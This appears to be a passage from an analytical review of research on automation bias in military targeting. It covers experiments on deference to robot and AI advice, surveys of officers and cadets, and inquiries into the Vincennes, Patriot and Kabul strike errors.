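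The robot's advice was random, and it disagreed with participants in half the trials, whether or not they were right. Before the task, it told them that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the final decision was theirs. The researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and explained that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice. Participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were right.

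In the first experiment, 135 students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 American adults, taking part online, reversed theirs in 67.3 per cent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Participants in both experiments almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed with it. The loss of about 20 percentage points therefore applies only to the trials with disagreement, and it was roughly half as large over all trials.

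The decisions to fire followed much the same pattern. When the robot disagreed, participants acted against their own first identification in 61.9 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 66.7 per cent in the second. Those who kept to their first answer had been more confident in it than those who deferred to the robot. People who rated the robot as intelligent deferred more often. The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projected one. A plain machine that showed its answers in a text box, the design closest to a label on a targeting officer's screen, persuaded people in 65.1 per cent of disagreements, against 67.9 per cent for a talking humanoid.

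Participants reversed "enemy" identifications more readily than "civilian" ones, with estimated odds about 1.6 times as high. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less susceptible to bad advice to harm someone than to bad advice to hold back. If that is true of targeters, it would work in the same direction as the Protocol's presumption of civilian status. But the researchers took care to make participants think about dead children, and an officer working through a list of names may have no such reminder.

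It is less clear how unreasonable the participants were. Suppose a participant is right 72 per cent of the time and believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time and that their errors are independent. She would expect to be right and the robot wrong in about 14 per cent of trials, and the opposite in about 22 per cent. When they disagree, the robot is therefore more likely to be right, by about three to two, and she should change her answer. Participants in the second experiment did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves, and their mistake was to believe this with almost no evidence.

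Holbrook and colleagues point out that a robot that disagrees half the time might have aroused suspicion. But a robot that was right 80 per cent of the time would have disagreed with this participant in about 4.4 of 12 trials, compared with six for the random robot. Few people would notice that difference without being told the right answers. Targeters can lack the same feedback when nobody investigates the strikes they approve.

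The experiment differs from the cockpit studies because participants had nothing left to check. Skitka's students could look at a gauge, but here the symbol had gone by the time the robot gave its opinion. Holbrook and colleagues therefore measured how readily uncertain people defer, not whether they neglect available evidence. They also had no human adviser for comparison, so their results cannot establish whether people would have deferred as much to a confident stranger. They say the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and recommend repeating the work with soldiers, police officers and medical staff.

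### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024) did include human advisers. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using a guide to its features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

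In most rounds, respondents then received an opinion from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser's description mentioned either "extensive testing and training" or testing and training that were still going on. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right.

Respondents changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how this varied with a person's background in AI, which they measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to use it well. In their statistical model, the probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent for people with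 more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

This curve is evidence of how often people took advice, but it does not directly measure automation bias, because it combines changes from right to wrong with changes from wrong to right. The fall at the upper end could therefore mean better judgement or just more stubbornness. That end also rests on few people, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that could reach 1, and only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. A separate result supports the idea that knowledge helps. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

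Respondents who did well in the practice rounds changed their answers less often. Those with no correct practice answers changed theirs more than 25 per cent of the times they received an AI recommendation, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. The average practice score is a problem for the study as a whole. It was 2.65 out of five, when guessing between the two possible answers would average 2.5, even though the practice rounds had clear pictures and no time limit. A person who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer her own answer to anyone else's, so changing it is weak evidence of bias.

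Participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about three percentage points. Those rounds could differ from the easier ones in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, and they always came later, so the result does not measure the effect of time pressure alone.

Respondents changed their answers most often for the human analyst described as extensively trained. When the description mentioned unfinished training, they preferred the AI. At least some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to take advice from anyone who seems qualified. That readiness can still cause harm, but the result suggests comparing software with the human analysts commanders would otherwise follow.

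### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the survey in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To study wrong advice, they used only the easier rounds, in which a respondent could check the answer against the guide.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
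|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Changed to a wrong answer from the AI, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Changed to a wrong answer from the AI, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice, after statistical controls | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change to a correct answer from the AI, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

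The difference between 14 and 23 per cent does not by itself show that the cadets did better, because a person who never changes an answer never corrects a mistake. The results on wrong advice are more informative, and both sets of figures in the table suggest that cadets followed it less than half as often as the public. The higher percentages, 8.3 and 18.2, are the better guide to how people respond when the AI is wrong, because the lower ones are calculated from a total that includes rounds in which its advice was correct.

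Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that the two groups were equally reluctant to accept good advice. This conclusion is doubtful. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a respondent's first answer, but their totals are about what all the easier rounds with AI advice would give. For the cadets, 236 people times five rounds times 44 per cent is about 519, and the paper reports 516. For the public, the same calculation gives about 1,580, against a reported 1,592. If they did include every round, a cadet whose correct first answer the AI confirmed would count as having rejected correct advice, because he did not change his answer.

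The same problem would make the cadets' advantage on wrong advice look too small. If a respondent's first answer was already wrong and the AI gave the same answer, it could not mislead her, but the round would count as one in which she resisted it. If first answers in these rounds were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice contradicted the cadets' first answers 77 per cent of the time and the public's 52 per cent. On that assumption, when wrong advice contradicted their first answers, the cadets gave way in about 11 per cent of cases and the public in about 35 per cent.

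The cadets seem to have resisted wrong advice better, but the reason is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets could do the task and had learned from feedback in practice that their own answers were usually right, whereas the comparison group had scored little better than chance. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Some members of the public may also have tried less hard than cadets whose course director had asked them to take part.

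AI education may not explain the cadets' results, because in the same statistical model a person's background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, better-informed respondents within each group should also have followed wrong advice less often, unless the sample was too small to show this.

The surveys were also three years apart. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time many people had used chatbots that sometimes invent facts. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person still knew little about AI, but people's expectations of AI could still have changed. On balance, the public agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, and the cadets disagreed. Three years of experience with chatbots could have produced that difference without any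 military training. The public sample also came from nine countries and was 43 per cent male, whereas 72 per cent of the cadets were male. A better comparison would give the same survey in the same month to cadets and to other American students of their age.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. The matched public sample hardly responded to the description of testing. The cadets seem to have been trying to calibrate their reliance on the advice. But the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right, so they were responding to a claim about testing, much as an officer does when a contractor assures her that a product works.

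The aircraft task can show whether people abandon a correct identification when an adviser contradicts it, and whether people who are good at the task do so less. This is relevant to an operator who has a few seconds to tell a friendly aircraft from a hostile one. The task covers only commission errors, because respondents had no chance to notice anything the adviser had failed to mention. The advice was also wrong about half the time, so the survey could not reproduce the trust that builds slowly when software has been right for weeks.

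No respondent had to make a legal judgement either, let alone under fire. Visible features determined who was hostile, as they did on Kogler's range. An officer who must decide whether a man carrying a crate is taking a direct part in hostilities has no such features to rely on.

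## Surveys and interviews with military personnel

To find out whether a tool has made legal judgements worse, researchers need to know how people judge without it. A survey of officers and academics provides at least some of this information for proportionality. Researchers have also surveyed and interviewed military personnel about their views on AI and how their organisations use it.

### How many deaths would be excessive

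*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how consistently people apply the proportionality rule. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public. Three of the researchers, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, had already described the study in a longer Hebrew report, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (2019).

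Each participant read about two possible attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. Both descriptions stated that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants who considered the target legitimate then had to say how many civilian deaths would be acceptable. In the basic version of the question, they could answer none, almost any number, or up to a number they named. They could also say that they could not give a reasoned answer.

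The academics and officers seemed to understand the rule. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. But those who named a number disagreed widely about what it should be.

| Group | Headquarters: median (range of the middle half) | Air base: median (range of the middle half) |
|---|---|---|
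| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| US public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

A quarter of these officers would allow no more than 30 deaths in the attack on the headquarters, and another quarter would allow 200 or more. A few gave very large figures, which raised the officers' average to 11,448. The table also understates the disagreement because it leaves out everyone who answered "none" or "almost any number". Only 66 academics and 99 officers named a number for the headquarters.

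Statman and colleagues found no substantial difference between lawyers and philosophers, or between officers with and without combat experience. Nationality mattered more than expertise. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* reports that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American ones.

The scenarios probably exaggerate how much real commanders would disagree. Participants had to imagine how much destroying "the main headquarters" would achieve, so some of them may have disagreed about the target's military value rather than about how many deaths that value could justify. A commander would know his plan and could discuss it with his staff. The law also leaves room for some disagreement. Limits of 40 and 60 deaths could both be reasonable, but it is harder to argue that limits of 30 and 200 both are.

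Amichai Cohen, a law professor quoted by the Israel Democracy Institute, concludes that the proportionality rule should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that the disagreement gives serious reason to doubt that experts can offer practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the decision-maker's character.

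This disagreement makes it hard to say that a tool has made someone's proportionality judgement worse. Suppose an officer would accept up to 60 deaths in the attack on the headquarters, but accepts 120 after software has rated the attack as proportionate. Both figures fall within the middle half of the officers' answers, so there is no expert consensus that the second is a mistake. A critic would have to fault how the officer reached it, for instance by showing that he never asked who the 120 people were.

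Researchers could still measure whether software raises or lowers officers' answers by giving it to a random half of them. They would need many officers because opinions vary widely. If the answers are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, each group would need about 190 officers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 50 per cent rise in the typical answer. Testing the same officers with and without the software would probably require fewer.

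Researchers could also check whether officers using the software still allow more harm for a more valuable target. Greater agreement alone would not show that the software had helped, because experts can agree on a mistake, as Statman and colleagues point out. If every officer copied a recommended limit of 150 deaths, they would agree perfectly without making the assessment themselves.

### What US officers say about trusting AI

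*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were between 36 and 55 years old. Lushenko describes the sample as small and elite, which limits how far the results apply to other officers, and especially to other armies.

The officers read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. Lushenko randomly varied nine features:

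- the platform, which could be on the ground, in the air or in space;
- the purpose, such as strikes or gathering intelligence;
- its precision;
- how far it operated without human control;
- the number of civilian casualties;
- the number of friendly soldiers saved;
- its contribution to the mission;
- whether it was subject to US, international or no regulation;
- which other country had adopted it.

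After each scenario, the officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to run from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). Because he varied the features independently, a method called a conjoint experiment, he could estimate how much each affected trust on average.

The officers' average trust was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. They also trusted manually operated AI less than AI under shared control, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Using a fully autonomous system for strikes reduced trust further. Trust rose from 0.59 at the lowest level of precision to 0.70 at the highest, and was higher with either US or international regulation than with none. Civilian casualties had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 at the highest level of casualties.

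Lushenko's earlier commentary on the survey, *Trust but verify* (2024), states that service members question the merits of working with these machines. Some of their comments support this; one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But average trust was above the scale's midpoint of 0.5 for fully autonomous systems, and even for the least precise systems. The officers might be better described as mildly trusting, with strong reservations about particular uses.

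Their comments also show how they might misjudge a real system. One wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems that no human could be held accountable for, but a system can score above 95 percent on some measures and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Another would accept civilian casualties if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers, though the proportionality rule sets no such ratio.

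Officers taking the survey also learned how precise the technology was and how many civilians its use killed, which targeters rarely know. Officers may still rely on a system whose civilian casualties nobody has counted, even if they distrust one known to have killed 200 civilians.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the scenarios did not vary the level of decision. He argues that officers probably apply similar considerations at every level, and cites a study of senior British officers by Miron and colleagues that suggests the same. He also cites Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) as evidence that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. If they do, their answers about one may not reliably indicate their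 attitudes towards the other. Kahn and colleagues interpret Lushenko's work with Sparrow as showing that some military personnel trust AI in theory but have a conservative view of how forces should use and oversee it.

Trust may not predict what officers do. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may authorise tools they distrust, which he called a serious problem. An officer might approve a tool because a superior wants it or because the enemy has one. An officer who does trust a tool may still check its output carefully.

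Lushenko also claims that his findings contradict scholars who say that service members defer uncritically to machines. The survey could not test whether they do, because it never gave the officers a recommendation to accept or reject. The survey shows which features of a technology officers consider important when they have time to think.

### Interviews about systems in use

Interviewers can ask how staff work with a system in practice, including how they cope when it does not suit them. *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, Klonowska's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, combines legal analysis with 16 interviews she conducted between January 2022 and August 2024. She also made field observations and spent three months at West Point.

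Eight of her interviewees are unnamed American and Dutch military practitioners. The other eight include two heads of data science, the head and deputy head of West Point's law department, and the commander of Task Force 59, a US Navy unit that experimented with drones and AI. Several were therefore responsible for developing or introducing AI, so they knew the subject in detail but may also have had a reason to defend their projects. The unnamed practitioners may have spoken more freely, but readers cannot tell how many had worked on targeting. The same problem affects anonymous Israeli officers' accounts of Lavender. Sixteen interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is.

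Klonowska found that introducing AI is slow and difficult, despite the promise of faster and better decisions. Systems are continually modified and retrained, a process she calls "techno-legal tinkering", and this also changes what commanders regard as reasonable. Software engineers sometimes do this work near the front, correcting a system when its performance fluctuates.

Software updates make it harder for analysts to judge how far to rely on a system. An analyst may learn over several weeks that a classifier is reliable on trucks but poor on people. If an engineer then retrains it overnight, her experience may be out of date without her knowing it. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026), Klonowska said that forces usually cannot test updated systems adequately and that even a small change to the code can have large consequences.

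Some systems attach confidence scores to their outputs to indicate how likely each output is to be right. Klonowska reports that armed forces struggle to interpret these scores and that users often find them frustrating. Forces have therefore experimented with setting a confidence threshold in advance so that users reject the system less often.

If a force sets the confidence threshold at 0.6 and the display shows labels without scores, a truck that scores 0.62 as a rocket launcher looks as certain as one that scores 0.99. The officer may accept both labels more readily because she cannot see the machine's uncertainty. Showing the score would not settle the legal question. Klonowska warns that confidence scores do not translate directly into the law's concept of doubt and are not reliable guides without an understanding of the system in its context of use.

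She found a similar problem with dashboards that combine many sources on one screen, which their promoters call a "single pane of glass". Software chooses what appears on the screen, and in Task Force 59 several companies' systems contributed to it. A commander may believe he sees everything relevant when he sees only what those systems selected.

Klonowska also examines attempts to build the standard of the reasonable commander into software. She concludes that such software does not make decisions objective, because developers make subjective choices when they select data and design the model. The officers' disagreement over proportionality illustrates this. A developer who trained software on their answers about the headquarters would have to decide whether to follow those who allowed 30 deaths or those who allowed 200. Using the median of 50 would make a figure that many of them rejected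 look like the answer for everyone.

The thesis lists operational tempo and the reduction of "legal breaks" among the constraints on deliberation. The phrase suggests pauses to consider the law before an attack continues, and a faster process would leave less room for them. In the University of Amsterdam interview, Klonowska said that forces operating at high speed do not have time for additional precautions in practice. This lack of time does not excuse a force that set the pace itself.

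Her thesis also considers how the law might discourage commanders from rejecting a machine's output. A commander might fear that investigators would judge him more harshly for overruling a correct warning than for following a wrong one. If so, he could distrust the software and still follow it to protect himself.

### Stated caution and actual checking

The officers in Lushenko's survey preferred AI that left people some control, but people who have control may not use it. The students in Skitka's study could check every gauge themselves, yet they overlooked many of the events that their automated aid failed to announce. Similarly, an officer could sincerely insist on human oversight in a survey and then approve a wrong recommendation after a brief look.

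People also report their own checking unreliably, as Mosier's pilots did. A targeting officer may sincerely tell an interviewer that he always examines the video, but only a record of what he opened, and for how long, could confirm it.

In the West Point experiment, the cadets were more doubtful of AI than the public and followed its wrong advice less often. This is some reason to take the officers' stated caution seriously, although the cadets' doubts may not be why they followed wrong advice less often.

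Interviews can reveal influences on behaviour that experimenters often remove. In most experiments on automation bias, the researchers decide how reliable the aid is and give everyone the same amount of time. An interviewer could learn that engineers had changed the software, or that an officer who could find an error in two minutes had only twenty seconds because her headquarters expected fifty names by evening. An interviewer could also ask whether the legal adviser saw a target folder while the staff were still considering alternatives or only after the aircraft had taken off.

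An armed force could combine the two methods by planting errors in the target folders for an exercise, counting how many the staff caught, and then interviewing them about the ones they missed.

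## Accident inquiries from 1988 to 2021

When an attack kills the wrong people, an official inquiry may reconstruct it from recordings and testimony, sometimes to the second. Inquiries can therefore examine conditions that experiments cannot reproduce, such as a crew under fire or a missile battery still waiting for its radios.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the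 crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which uses radar and computers to track aircraft and display data about them.

According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, stayed inside its assigned air corridor, and sent code 6760 in Mode III, the transponder mode that civil aircraft use. Aegis tracked all this correctly but did not identify what kind of aircraft it was. An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy", which was routine for an unidentified aircraft flying out to sea from Iran.

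The F-14 identification came from a separate readout, where the ship's identification supervisor saw code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large display in front of the captain. But the readout did not follow an aircraft automatically. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not adjust the range for almost 90 seconds, so the readout was still picking up replies from around the airport. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code, and that unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal to the ship.

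The captain, Will Rogers, received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the petty officer who relayed aircraft data began reporting that it was descending, although the readout at his own station showed it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him, and said afterwards that he had "no reason to doubt them".

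When Rogers decided to fire, he had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds and had first heard 20 to 30 seconds earlier that it was descending. He had spent most of the time since learning of the aircraft watching the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn to aim the other had thrown books and equipment across the room. The airliner had not answered repeated radio warnings, probably because its pilot was busy on other frequencies. One officer stood up and suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

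### Did the crew reject a correct machine?

Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. Fogarty's findings contradict this account. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of Fogarty's report that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The civil code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian either, because Iranian military aircraft had also used Mode III and sometimes followed civil air routes.

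The crew had better data than they used. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's computers. But Rogers apparently never learned that the computers showed a climb, so he could not have rejected that output. The large display could not show altitude in real time, and his adviser did not check the figure. The petty officer may have misread his screen or confused altitude with range.

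The other mistake is closer to automation bias. The supervisor accepted a code on a readout without checking where it came from, and others treated his announcement as settled. But the petty officer recalled querying the aircraft again and getting only the civil mode. Even so, the readout had probably shown a real signal, which the supervisor attributed to the wrong aircraft.

Fogarty consulted two Navy medical specialists after his hearings had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the petty officer was convinced an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The crew's later memories are consistent with this. Several recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the ship reported to its superiors. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet on the way down, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. Mosier's pilots similarly remembered cues that had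 never appeared.

USS Sides, about 18 miles away, provides a rough comparison. It was tracking the same aircraft, which its captain judged to be no threat. He considered how far from his ship it would pass, the absence of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. Two of his crew said they had identified it as an airliner carrying pilgrims and told an officer, but the officer did not remember being told. Sides was not in the gunfight and the airliner was not heading towards it, so its crew had less reason to expect an attack.

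Recent experience may also have misled the Vincennes crew about how common airliners were in the area. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft 150 times, including Iranian military aircraft 125 times and airliners only twice. But ships mostly challenge aircraft that already look suspicious. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the air traffic control centre in Oman. Someone who remembered the challenges would expect a fighter, even though the overall traffic suggested an airliner.

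Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked the ship. Both may be partly right, since Rogers called the descent one piece of information among many, and we can't know what he would have decided in those 30 seconds without it.

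### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, describes how the Patriot's computer wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

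The computer classified missiles mainly by how they flew. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Two kinds of transponder query could have corrected the error. The battery sent an encrypted one, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded these into the battery's equipment. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown a friendly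 aircraft.

The British summary lists eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the transponder fault, and firing doctrine and training. Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and gave less attention to false alarms. The summary does not use the term "automation bias". Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

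The interpretation of the incident as automation bias came a little later. Coco notes that writers often use it as an example, and he cites Cummings's 2004 paper and a 2016 study by Paul Scharre. He adds that the operators could have overridden the machine, and asks whether they would have been criminally responsible if the aircraft had been civilian.

The label only partly fits the crew. They trusted a classification that was less reliable than they supposed, but they also ran the transponder query they had available, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the classification. They could have used the radio relay to ask about the track, or waited. The board believed that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile. The excessive trust is easier to attribute to the people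 who set such broad criteria and taught crews to rely on them.

American investigators emphasised different causes. Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the whole Patriot force and was more critical of the automation. In passages quoted by MIT Technology Review, it described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, and found that the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft. According to SpaceNews, the board also thought that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets.

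Eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Much less information is public about what that crew saw and how long they had. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's study of human performance in the shootdowns. His report *Patriot Wars*, published by the think tank CNAS in 2017, describes the causes of both as "a complex mix of human and machine failures". Hawley comes closer than the British board to finding automation bias, because he faults the crews' uncritical trust in the system, which he traces to how the Army trained and organised them.

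The Army had evidence of the problem before the war. According to a 2003 Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the system had positively identified too few aircraft in earlier exercises and tests in the region. The briefing advised crews to operate the Patriot manually and commanders to avoid leaving batteries on their own. The Defense Science Board called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. This history weakens any explanation based only on the two crews' thinking.

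### The Kabul strike and confirmation bias

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. The strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. US forces had intelligence that the Islamic State's Afghan branch was preparing another attack and would use a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul.

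Drones followed Ahmadi for about eight hours. The video showed him stopping at several places, picking up colleagues and a bag, and loading containers into the car. The analysts believed that one of the places was linked to the Islamic State and that the containers held explosives. The strike team fired soon after he parked. He had in fact been running errands for his employer and taking water home. No public finding suggests that software had nominated him as a target or labelled the containers, so the mistake seems to have been entirely human.

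The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake on 17 September after journalists reconstructed Ahmadi's day. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that the team had sincerely believed they were stopping an imminent attack. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but Said considered this easy to miss unless someone was looking for it.

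Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. It can make analysts falsely confident after watching eight hours of video, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that about one white Corolla in 200 belongs to an attacker, and that analysts see its driver do five things, such as loading containers, each only 1.2 times as likely for an attacker as for an ordinary driver. If the five are independent, the probability that he is an attacker rises to about 1.2 per cent. If the analysts treat each one as three times as likely for an attacker, they will estimate the probability at about 55 per cent. If they kept interpreting ambiguous video this way, watching more of it would make them more certain but no more accurate.

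Automation bias concerns conclusions that come from a machine, whereas confirmation bias can reinforce any belief, including one based on an informant's report or a bombing three days earlier. Confirmation bias also does not necessarily lead people to check less. An analyst with confirmation bias may watch all of the video and interpret it as showing preparations for an attack, while an officer with automation bias may never open it.

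Automation bias can lead to confirmation bias. If software had labelled Ahmadi's car as a threat that morning, the analysts might have accepted the label too readily and then interpreted the rest of his day to fit it. Similarly, the misattributed code led the Vincennes crew to think the aircraft might be an F-14, and the petty officer then reported a descent that his screen did not show. Telling analysts how often a tool is wrong might weaken the initial belief, but it would not have helped the team in Kabul. They needed someone to argue that Ahmadi was an ordinary driver, and Said recommended assigning a person to that role.

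### How often misidentification harms civilians

Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the US military and at the research organisation CNA, has attributed roughly half of the incidents in which US forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan to misidentification. US forces in these cases attacked civilians they had mistaken for fighters. In some other incidents, they attacked a genuine target without realising that civilians were nearby.

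If Lewis is right, a large part of civilian harm comes from factual mistakes, which better information could in principle prevent. That would challenge the common assumption that most civilian harm happens when commanders knowingly accept some deaths in order to hit a lawful target. His figure is a share of harmful incidents, so it does not show how often identifications were wrong. An army that misidentified one person in a thousand and one that misidentified one in ten could both find that half their harmful incidents began with a misidentification. Classifying an incident also takes judgement, because the force has to establish afterwards who the dead were.

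In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Lewis and his CNA colleague Andrew Ilachinski propose software that would warn a force about possible mistakes. It could alert the crew when civilians enter the area, when the scene no longer matches the one staff used to estimate collateral damage, or when the crew may have lost the original target and begun following a different car or person. It could also recognise protective symbols such as a red cross.

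A detector for people might have drawn attention to the child in the courtyard. Two minutes would have been enough time to hold fire if the team had believed the alert. Software that only recognises objects could not have shown that the containers held water or that Ahmadi worked for an aid organisation. Misinterpreting what is seen is harder to prevent than failing to notice a person, and it may be the more common error in Lewis's category of misidentification. If misidentification causes half of all incidents and a tool prevented a third of the misidentification cases, the total would fall by a sixth.

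As with missing markers, a crew may take the absence of an alert to mean that a courtyard is empty, so testers would also have to count the children the software fails to detect. Lewis and Ilachinski's study describes what such tools could do but does not test them with crews.

### Hindsight and the selection of failures

Inquiries are best at establishing what the equipment recorded. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's tapes proved Crowe wrong in initially telling the public that Flight 655 was diving and outside its normal corridor. But investigators could not recover what Rogers and his closest advisers had called up on their own displays. Fogarty depended on interviews to learn what they had looked at and believed, and the people interviewed knew by then that they had killed 290 civilians.

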